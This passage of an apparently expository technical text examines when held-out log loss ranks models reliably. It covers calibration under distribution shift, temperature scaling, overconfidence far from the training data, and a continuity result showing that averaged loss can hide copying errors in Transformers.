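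The average over tasks also combines tasks on which the models rank differently. Most of the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, where the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model has a loss of 5.33. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, the C4 model has slightly lower losses. Whether FineWeb-Edu is the better training text therefore depends on what the model is for.

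Models trained on the same text usually have more similar losses. When trained on C4, Llama and Mamba have average validation losses of 3.58 and 3.61, and test losses of 4.78 and 4.75. But a slightly lower validation loss doesn't always mean a lower test loss. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama has a lower validation loss than Mamba (3.58 against 3.63) but a higher test loss (4.04 against 3.88).

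### From loss to correct answers

In a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right option a higher probability than before and still rate a wrong one as more likely. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that one group of Mamba models never did better than chance on a set of hard science questions, even though their loss on the correct answers fell along the expected curve.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks. They found that as the loss on general text fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

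Lourie and colleagues' figure of 39% comes from testing whether a simple formula can extrapolate results from small models to larger ones. A task on which performance improves suddenly fails this test, but the model with the lower loss may still be the better one. Loss could therefore put models in roughly the right order on more than 39% of tasks. This defence of choosing by loss does not apply to tasks where performance falls or shows no trend.

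Lourie and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the validation text. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another corpus, RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups had the same relation between loss and performance on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation text reversed which training corpus looked better, even though the models and their answers were the same. A corpus with more code would lower a model's loss on code without necessarily making it better at conversation.

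Some irregular results may come from the choice of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but a clearer one in another. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of validation losses in the first study. As with the genetic models, a trend is hard to see when scores are nearly equal. They also say that better measurement methods might make the trends more reliable. Their evidence comes from only two earlier projects.

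Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) report a more favourable result in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. To study what to do when fresh training text runs out, they trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters in three ways: on fresh text once, on the same text repeatedly, and on a mixture of the text and another language model's paraphrases of it. When they plotted performance on each task against loss on held-out documents, models of all sizes and training methods fell on a single curve. This was true both for accuracy on tests such as HellaSwag and for the log loss of correct answers on harder tasks such as school mathematics.

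Qin and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that validation loss is enough to predict performance "regardless of training settings". All the training text was drawn or paraphrased from one corpus, Dolma-3, and the validation documents came from Dolma-3 too. The paraphrases changed the style, for example by turning documents into tables or lists of questions, so the curve held under some change in the training distribution. But the experiment did not compare models trained on different corpora, as the table above does. Its largest model was also small by present standards.

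Using validation text closer to the task doesn't always solve the problem. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) measured the average loss of openly available models on text from the tasks themselves. Models with the same loss could still have different accuracies on MMLU and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The researchers attribute this to the average treating every token as equally important. For example, a solution might have 19 tokens of wording and one token that gives the answer. A model with a loss of 0.5 on each wording token and 2.0 on the answer has an average loss of 0.575. Another with 0.6 on each wording token and 0.2 on the answer has a slightly worse average of 0.58. Yet the first model gives the correct answer a probability of 14%, and the second gives it 82%.

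Ge, Xing and their co-workers therefore learn a weight for each token, so that the weighted loss predicts task accuracy. They fitted the weights using a validation set of 550 examples and the known scores of other models, and the predictions improved considerably. This is no longer selection by likelihood alone, because it also requires other models' scores on the task, which don't exist if nobody has tested the task yet.

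### Comparing checkpoints and comparing recipes

These results disagree less than they seem to, because the studies compared different kinds of models. Models trained on the same text with the same method differ mainly in how much they have learned, so their losses on different texts tend to fall together. Changing the training text also changes what models learn, so models with the same average loss can have different strengths. Miller and colleagues saw something similar with photographs from wildlife cameras. Networks first trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. On the satellite images, both kinds of network followed the same line, so training on outside data does not always change the line.

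Validation loss is therefore a useful guide for choosing between model sizes or optimiser settings when the training text is fixed, unless the differences in loss are tiny. Choosing between training texts is harder. We can't compare models by their losses on held-out text from their own corpora, because one corpus may be easier to predict than another. Testing every model on the same validation text avoids this problem, but it favours models whose training text resembles the validation text.

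Held-out likelihood can mislead even when it is used to compare checkpoints from a single training run, if the model will do a different kind of task. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) took molecules written as strings of symbols and trained models to fill in hidden ones, then used the models to predict chemical properties. They compared 17 checkpoints from one run of a 4.9-million-parameter model on 36 property-prediction tasks.

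The loss on hidden symbols fell throughout training. Sagawa and Kojima tested how useful the model's internal representation of molecules had become by freezing the model and training only a linear predictor on top of it. On 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with lower loss tended to predict the property worse, as measured by rank correlation. Average performance peaked during the first of four passes through the training data. When they instead retrained the whole model for each task, performance stopped improving early but did not decline in the same way. Larger models, by contrast, mostly had both lower loss and better performance.

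Sagawa and Kojima also measured the loss on hidden symbols in the molecules from the property-prediction tasks, and it fell too, so a shift in the molecules doesn't seem to be the cause. The models were getting better at predicting the target's inputs, p(x), while their representations became less useful for predicting the outputs, p(y|x). Validating on molecules more like the target's would therefore not have revealed the problem. The task had changed from completing a string to predicting a property, and the log loss measured only how well the models completed strings.

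Sagawa and Kojima tried two other measures, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on the direction of the parameter updates, but neither predicted performance reliably. They recommend checking candidate models on a small validation set from the target task. A small set can be enough to detect substantial differences. With 500 labelled cases for each of two models, accuracies of 80% and 85% differ by about two standard errors, and testing both models on the same cases usually makes the comparison more precise. If the target is still unknown, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for the behaviour the application requires, such as similar performance across groups of patients or on images from a different instrument.

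## How networks trained by likelihood respond to unfamiliar inputs

Training a classifier on log loss doesn't guarantee that it will be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The training tends to make it ever more confident on the training data, and far from those data its confidence may go up or down. A hospital that has no labelled cases from its own patients can still see the probability the network gives to each diagnosis, but staff can't rely on a low probability to identify every unfamiliar case that should go to a doctor.

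### Why confidence keeps rising during training

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 5 in favour of the right class gives it a probability of 0.993 and a log loss of 0.0067 nats. A gap of 10 gives 0.99995 and 0.00005 nats. As in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by widening the gaps, which makes it more confident without any new evidence.

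*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows how fast the gaps widen for a linear classifier when a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. Under gradient descent, the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so weights that reach a certain size after a thousand steps need about a million steps to reach twice that size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the weights converge in direction but not in length.

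The growth is harmful when the final boundary misclassifies some held-out examples. Widening every gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.0067 nats on a correct example and raises it by almost 5 on a wrong one, so the average loss rises if more than about one example in 750 is wrong. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Between the 50th and 4,000th pass through the data, the weights of the last layer doubled in size and the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out log loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

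Soudry and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training. That makes sense if only the predicted class matters. For someone who needs the probabilities, the network from later in training is worse, even on source data.

Two common remedies are temperature scaling and label smoothing. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant, chosen after training to minimise the log loss on held-out source data. Label smoothing changes the training targets, for example from 1 to 0.975 for the correct class when there are two. The loss is then lowest when the two logits differ by 3.7, so widening the gap further raises the loss. But both remedies are normally fitted to source data, so they don't determine how the network behaves on other data.

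### Confidence that rises with distance

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) asked what happens when an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. The scaled input moves along a straight line, and because the regions are convex, it can never return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

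In that last region, the gap between the two highest logits usually grows in proportion to the scale of the input. If there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.02 per unit of scale, the confidence is 0.88 at a scale of 100 and 0.99995 at 500. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every starting input the confidence approaches 1, unless two classes have identical weights in the region, which they think hardly ever happens in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling can't prevent this. Dividing the logits by 2 only doubles the scale at which the confidence reaches 0.99995, from 500 to 1,000.

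Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distances to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data, even when trained on log loss. Log loss alone therefore doesn't explain why other networks are highly confident there.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then lowered any pixel value above the maximum to the maximum. On each of the four data sets, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. These images are odd, however, because at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values end up at the maximum.

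### Confidence that drifts back to the average

Confidence is often lower on unfamiliar images that have not been scaled up. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 0.83 on random noise and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A confidence of 0.80 is still far too high, because none of the classifier's ten labels fits a house number, and equal probabilities for all ten would give 0.10.

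Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this fall is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach the constant prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained on log loss, this constant is the class frequencies in the training data. For a network that predicts a normal distribution over a number, it is the mean and variance of the training targets.

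Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how signals pass through the network. The weights of the later layers respond mainly to a few directions, which the features of familiar inputs line up with. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant prediction. They also prove parts of this account for a simplified network. In that network, the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the training set's class frequencies only if those examples contain a similar mix of classes.

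Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data have a disease, so the bias terms contribute log odds of −2.2. If a familiar scan's features add or subtract 5, the probability of disease is 0.94 or 0.0007. If an unfamiliar scan's features contribute only a tenth as much, the probability is 0.15 or 0.06, which is close to the original 10%. But a doctor may not recognize this as doubt, because the network still gives "healthy" a probability of around 0.9. That is much too high if half of the new hospital's patients have the disease.

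Kang and colleagues found the pattern in eight data sets, which included corrupted photographs, sketches of everyday objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the outputs generally were to the constant. In the networks that predicted a variance, the variance rose with the shift, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking towards zero. The result for product reviews is weaker evidence because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified, and networks are usually less confident about misclassified inputs.

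Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors, produced larger features than ordinary images and moved the outputs further from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring moved the outputs towards the constant, but speckled noise raised the estimated age. They suggest that the network may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

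Whether a network is being cautious when its predictions drift to a constant also depends on what it predicts. In another experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned nothing. A network trained by squared error to predict the points for each option falls back on −3.5 for each of ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained by log loss never abstained, because it always chose its most probable class. That comparison is a little unfair to log loss, since the classifier could also be made to abstain whenever its highest probability is below 0.8.

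### When to expect each behaviour

The same network can show both behaviours, depending on scale. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar kind of input, the logit gap grows by only 0.02 per unit of scale. At an ordinary scale of 10, the gap is 0.2 and the confidence is 0.55, close to the frequencies of two equally common classes. At a scale of 500, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995.

Confidence is therefore more likely to rise when an input can go far outside its usual range, as when someone enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. Predictions are more likely to drift towards the class frequencies when each value stays in its usual range but the overall pattern is unfamiliar, as in a heavily blurred photograph. Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers aren't piecewise linear.

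An unfamiliar input may also have features that the network has learned to respond to, as with the wrinkles. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if it has features that distinguish cats from dogs. They also trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on those features scored 0.537 at telling dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance. In such cases the signal needn't shrink, so we have no reason to expect confidence to fall.

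### How calibration worsened in the 2019 benchmark

Most shifts are less extreme than these examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how a network's probabilities change as a shift increases. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. In a separate test on predicting ad clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categories in the input with random ones.

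They reported log loss and expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error can be misleading on its own, because a model that predicts the class frequencies for every input has no calibration error as long as those frequencies hold, but its predictions can't tell cases apart.

With every method tested, accuracy and the quality of the probabilities got worse as the shift increased. The table gives medians over all the shifted versions of each data set.

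| Method | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 calibration error | ImageNet log loss | ImageNet calibration error | Ad-click log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.12 | 0.127 | 2.91 | 0.102 | 0.79 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.87 | 0.049 | 2.84 | 0.072 | 0.83 |
| Dropout, averaged over many random passes | 0.77 | 0.034 | 3.05 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.65 | 0.037 | 2.45 | 0.032 | 0.55 |

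Temperature scaling worked well on the source and under small shifts, but its calibration error rose sharply as the shift increased. On the advertising data, it gave a higher log loss than no correction. The temperature corrects for overconfidence on the source, which may be quite different from overconfidence on the target.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points, did best overall. If three of five networks give one class a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01, the average is 0.60. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help under medium or large shifts. An approximate Bayesian network did best on shifted images of digits but was hard to train on larger problems.

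Even the ensembles were unreliable. In a test on bacterial DNA, Ovadia and colleagues mixed sequences from the ten classes used in training with sequences from 60 new ones. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

### Newer networks

Researchers have reached different conclusions about calibration as networks have changed. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that researchers in 2017 found the networks of the time poorly calibrated, while others argued in 2021 that newer ones were well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

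As the researchers corrupted the photographs more severely, the newer networks' accuracy fell but their calibration improved. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the newer networks' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' error rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the newer networks' initial underconfidence.

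Suppose a network is right 86% of the time on the source data, with an average confidence of 77%. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 69%, it looks almost perfectly calibrated, but only because its initial underconfidence offsets a fall in confidence that was too small. Correcting the underconfidence would leave the network overconfident under shift. For the EVA network, temperature scaling fitted to ordinary photographs raised the calibration error by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption, compared with no scaling. The newer networks' better calibration under shift therefore doesn't show that they recognise unfamiliar inputs.

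In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or of the stain used on tissue samples. Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which had already been trained on large, general collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of these fine-tuned models gave the best results overall, so the advantage that ensembles showed in the 2019 benchmark still holds.

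For single models, the most effective method was to include a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, in the calibration data. However, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the source data. Someone who compares calibration methods only on source data may therefore reject the one that would work best on the target.

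*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a calibration method and evaluates it on Llama3-8B, a small language model, fine-tuned on one set of questions and tested on others. The paper reports that the method stays effective under this shift, but results from one small model are little evidence about the largest ones.

### The same source performance with different confidence elsewhere

Two networks can have the same log loss on the source distribution and make different predictions elsewhere, like the underspecified models that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Architecture and training method influence those predictions, so they can follow regular patterns like the one Kang and colleagues found. But the likelihood of the training data gives no reason to prefer one pattern to another.

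Hein and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one in the usual way and the other with an added penalty for being confident on noise images and on the variations of them that made it most confident. The two performed almost the same on test photographs, with error rates of 8.9% and 8.4% and average confidence of 0.949 and 0.948. But on random noise, average confidence was 0.825 for the ordinary network and 0.100 for the penalized one. On images of house numbers it was 0.80 and 0.26. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, both averaged 0.76, so the penalty didn't lower confidence on all unfamiliar images.

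A confidence value for an unfamiliar input therefore reflects how the network happens to extrapolate. Li and colleagues add that even a well-behaved classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which of the known labels fits the input, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should get low confidence, even though such digits may be common in the training data. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks may label a dog as a cat with high confidence.

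## Confident errors and the ranking of models on shifted data

A hospital that has labelled some of its own cases can compute each network's log loss on them and choose the network with the lowest. Evaluating on target cases avoids the mismatch with source data, but the network with the lowest log loss may still not be the most accurate. Log loss and accuracy are especially likely to disagree under distribution shift, because confidence learned on the source may be far too high for the target.

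### How a more accurate model can lose

Veličković and colleagues analyse a simple case, in which a model answers a yes-or-no question with the same confidence c every time. If a share a of its answers are right, the true outcome gets a probability of c in those cases and 1 − c in the others. The log loss is therefore

L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.60, and another is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99. Their log losses are 0.673 and 0.929, so the second model ranks lower even though it makes half as many errors. Each of its right answers has a loss of only 0.01 nats, but each wrong one has a loss of 4.61.

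To find the accuracy a′ at which a model with confidence c′ would tie with the 60% model, we put a′ and c′ into the formula, set the result equal to the 60% model's loss L and solve for a′:

a′ = (−log(1 − c′) − L) / (log c′ − log(1 − c′)).

For a confidence of 0.99, this is (4.605 − 0.673) / 4.595, or 85.6%. The table gives the result for other levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Accuracy needed to tie with the 60% model |
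|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60.0% |
| 0.80 | 67.5% |
| 0.90 | 74.2% |
| 0.99 | 85.6% |
| 0.999 | 90.3% |

Veličković and colleagues call such a line of equal loss an iso-perplexity curve. As confidence approaches 1, the accuracy needed to keep the loss the same approaches 100%, because a single error made with complete certainty has an infinite log loss. But it takes a lot of overconfidence to reverse the ranking. The 80% model would have beaten the 60% model at any confidence from 0.52 to 0.95.

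Underconfidence can also give the more accurate model a worse log loss. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.60 has a log loss of 0.551. A model that is right 78% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a log loss of 0.528, although it makes more than twice as many errors.

Real networks are more confident in some answers than in others, and Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no constant confidence that fits a network's actual accuracy and loss. For a model with 80% accuracy, the best constant confidence is 0.80, which gives a loss of 0.500. But suppose the model is right on 99% of one half of the cases, with a confidence of 0.99, and on 61% of the other half, with a confidence of 0.61. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its loss is 0.362. Log loss therefore also measures how well a model's confidence separates its safer answers from its riskier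 ones, which is useful information that accuracy doesn't provide.

### The parity experiment

To see how often such reversals happen in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to compute parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so 11010 has parity 1 and 01010 has parity 0. Transformers are known to have trouble extending this rule to strings longer than those they were trained on, because changing any one bit changes the answer.

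They trained the network for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They then tested each checkpoint on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. The rule was the same for both test sets, so this was a covariate shift, but reweighting could not correct it because the source distribution contained no 128-bit strings.

For each checkpoint, they recorded the log loss, the micro-F1 score (which equals accuracy when every case gets exactly one label) and the average entropy of the predictions, which is low when the network is confident. On the familiar lengths, the correlation between log loss and F1 was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were generally more accurate. On the long strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint there had one of the worst log losses and one of the lowest entropies.

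Log loss can rise even as accuracy improves. For example, a checkpoint that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 on every string. A later checkpoint that is right on 55% of the long strings, with a confidence of 0.95 in every answer, has learned something, but its average loss on the long strings is 1.38. That confidence may have been justified on short strings, where the network made few errors.

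The experiment used only one small network and one task, which the researchers chose partly because they expected confidence to cause trouble there. A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the accuracies were, and a few checkpoints with very high losses can affect it strongly. The experiment doesn't show whether log loss would still have misranked the checkpoints after a correction for overconfidence.

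### When overconfidence should count against a model

The argument for log loss is that it is a proper score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, define a loss as proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and as strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Log loss is strictly proper because a forecast's expected loss exceeds the minimum by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is zero only when the two match. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.8 therefore expects a worse score from reporting 0.99 than from reporting 0.8. Accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0.8, since both reports count as a forecast of rain.

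Whether the penalty for overconfidence is deserved depends on how people use the probabilities. Suppose acting on a wrong diagnosis costs 20, while a further test costs 1 and always reveals the right diagnosis. A doctor who trusts a confidence of 0.99 expects acting without the test to cost 0.2, and so skips the test. If the model is right only 80% of the time, the average cost is 4. With the 60% model, the doctor expects acting without the test to cost 8, and so orders it for every patient, at a cost of 1 each. The less accurate model therefore leads to better decisions, which is consistent with the ranking by log loss. But if no further test exists and the doctor must act on the more probable diagnosis, the average cost is 8 with the 60% model and 4 with the 80% model, so the ranking by accuracy is correct.

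However, two strictly proper scores can rank the same pair of wrong models differently. The Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, is also strictly proper. It is 0.48 for the 60% model and 0.39 for the 80% model, so the 80% model ranks higher, whereas it ranks lower by log loss. The rankings can differ because the Brier score of a wrong answer can't exceed 2, while its log loss has no upper limit. Ovadia and colleagues note that log loss can overemphasize very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. A hospital concerned about rare diseases might therefore prefer log loss.

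### Comparing models after recalibration

Temperature scaling easily corrects the 80% model's overconfidence. Dividing the logits by a constant above 1, called the temperature, lowers the confidence. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy stays the same. In a two-class problem, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit gap of 4.60 and a confidence of 0.80 to a gap of 1.39, so a temperature of 3.3 lowers the 80% model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80. Its log loss falls from 0.929 to 0.500, which is below the 60% model's.

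Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 photographs from 16.5% to 1.3%. On images, it generally did at least as well as methods with many more parameters, which suggests that much of those networks' miscalibration was uniform overconfidence.

Berta and colleagues split the expected log loss into a calibration error, which the best possible relabelling of the model's probabilities would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. The 80% model's loss of 0.929 consists of 0.429 calibration error and 0.500 refinement error. The 60% model is already calibrated, so its whole loss of 0.673 is refinement error. Temperature scaling reduces only the calibration error, and in this example it removes all of it.

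The two errors often reach their minimum at different points in training. Like Soudry and colleagues, Guo and colleagues saw a network's test error fall while its log loss rose. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a temperature after each pass through the training data and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after scaling. In their tests on three image data sets, this gave a lower final log loss than choosing a checkpoint by its unscaled validation loss and scaling it afterwards. It also helped on most of the larger tabular data sets they tested, but the results were less clear on small ones.

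*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) similarly recommends comparing different models' log-likelihoods only at each model's optimal temperature, and reports that this significantly changes the results. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) finds that temperature scaling, or averaging several networks, can reverse which model performs better, especially when the data are noisy. The comparison after scaling is the relevant one if engineers will recalibrate the chosen model before using it, but the unscaled loss is the right measure if they will use the model's probabilities as they are.

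### Why a source temperature may not suit the target

Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation and test data came from the same distribution. *PseudoCal* (2023) describes how correct predictions lower the fitted temperature, which sharpens the predicted probabilities, while wrong predictions raise it, which flattens them. The best temperature balances these two effects, so it rises if a shift produces more wrong predictions without lowering the network's confidence.

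Suppose the 80% model was right 97% of the time on the source, again with a confidence of 0.99. Fitting a temperature there gives 1.32, which lowers the confidence to 0.97. On the target, this reduces the model's log loss from 0.929 to 0.726, which is still worse than the 60% model's 0.673. Only a temperature fitted on the target reverses the ranking.

A more flexible correction doesn't solve the problem if engineers fit it to the same source data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. It derives a formula for the best temperature after a shift, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the temperatures that were best in practice. Corrections that adjust each node separately, when fitted to source data, failed in the same direction as a single temperature.

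A source temperature can even be worse than no correction, as it was on Ovadia and colleagues' advertising data and in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020). In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), researchers fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from CheXpert and applied them to X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. The calibration error barely improved, while confidence in wrong predictions rose for all four combinations of model and disease. The temperatures were below 1, so they raised the confidence of right and wrong answers alike. For example, a temperature of 0.8 turns a confidence of 0.88 into 0.92. This may be worthwhile when nearly all the answers are right, but it makes the remaining errors harder for a doctor to notice.

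Even a change in the mix of cases can worsen a model's calibration. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a language model with a calibration error of only 0.28% over all its test questions, but between 1.1% and 4.0% within each subject area. The model was overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others, and the errors cancelled in the pooled figure. They would no longer cancel on target data with more questions from one area. The paper recommends using a separate temperature for each area when the area is known.

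The evidence for language models more generally is mixed. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) asserts that a temperature fitted on one data set generalises poorly to others. But *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that scaling improved calibration outside the original domain for two models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral v0.3, though not significantly for Llama 3.1. Scaling may also be useless when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the remaining differences between logits are then mostly noise, so no temperature can recover how reliable each answer is.

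A hospital with labelled target cases can fit the temperature on some of them and compare the models on the rest. The fitting needs few cases because it estimates only one number. With 200 cases, the measured accuracy of the 80% model would typically be off by about 3 percentage points. Setting its confidence to 0.83 instead of 0.80 would raise the log loss by 0.003, far less than the 0.173 gap between the two models after scaling. Without target labels, the hospital can't calculate this temperature directly, and a temperature fitted on source data is only a guess.

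### An error that averaging hides

Log loss can also hide an error in a model with no calibration problem. Veličković and colleagues prove this for the task of copying a string of bits, using a continuity theorem from Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues' *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025). The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it, as most language models do. It also requires compact positional encodings, meaning that the numbers that encode each token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes.

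The theorem concerns two prompts of the same length that end in the same token. For any tolerance, however small, there is a fraction δ such that if the prompts differ in at most that fraction of their tokens, the network's output probabilities differ by no more than the tolerance. This fraction depends on the network but not on the length of the prompts. The theorem holds because attention, the Transformer's method of combining information, takes weighted averages over tokens. If the largest weight is at most ten times the smallest, for instance, one token in a thousand can't have more than about 1% of the total. Early tokens have more influence because they make up a larger share of the averages computed soon after them, but Pasten and colleagues show that the result still holds.

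The copying proof then has four steps.

1. Take a string, such as all zeros, that the network copies correctly at every length, always giving the right next bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin.
2. Flip one bit. In a string of N bits, this changes less than a fraction 1/N of the prompt, which is below δ once the string is long enough.
3. By continuity, the network's probabilities barely change, so the bits of the original string remain the more probable ones. If the network always outputs the more probable bit, it reproduces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.
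4. The log loss averages over all N bits. The loss on the flipped bit has an upper limit, because computers don't let the probabilities fall to exactly zero, so its contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as N grows.

Suppose the network gives each bit of the original string a probability of 0.999, and so gives the flipped bit 0.001. With 1,000 bits, its log loss on the altered string is 0.0079. A network that gives each bit of the altered string a probability of 0.99 would copy that string perfectly, but its log loss would be higher, at 0.0101. With 100,000 bits, the first network's log loss falls to 0.0011.

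Temperature scaling would not reveal the error, because the network with the faulty copy is right on 999 of 1,000 bits with a confidence of 0.999 and is therefore perfectly calibrated on that string. The log loss accurately measures performance on the typical bit, but a person copying an account number needs the whole string to be right.

The theorem proves only that such strings exist, and they may be rare. A random string of 1,000 bits differs from all zeros in about half its positions, so continuity doesn't imply that the network will copy it wrongly. The theorem also gives no practical estimate of how long a string must be before the failure begins. It is most relevant to tests with long, repetitive inputs in which a small detail matters.

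Pasten and colleagues tested several language models for continuity with a prompt of 190 zeros. When they replaced a random 0 with a 1, none of the models changed its prediction of the next symbol in any of 100 trials. This supports the theorem, but 0 is also a sensible guess after a long run of zeros containing a single 1, so the result isn't by itself evidence of an error.

In a clearer test, Veličković and colleagues had two networks copy strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a single 1. The networks were a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with about 4 billion parameters. As the strings grew longer, the networks' output probabilities for the two kinds of string became more alike. The probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed, while the log losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together.

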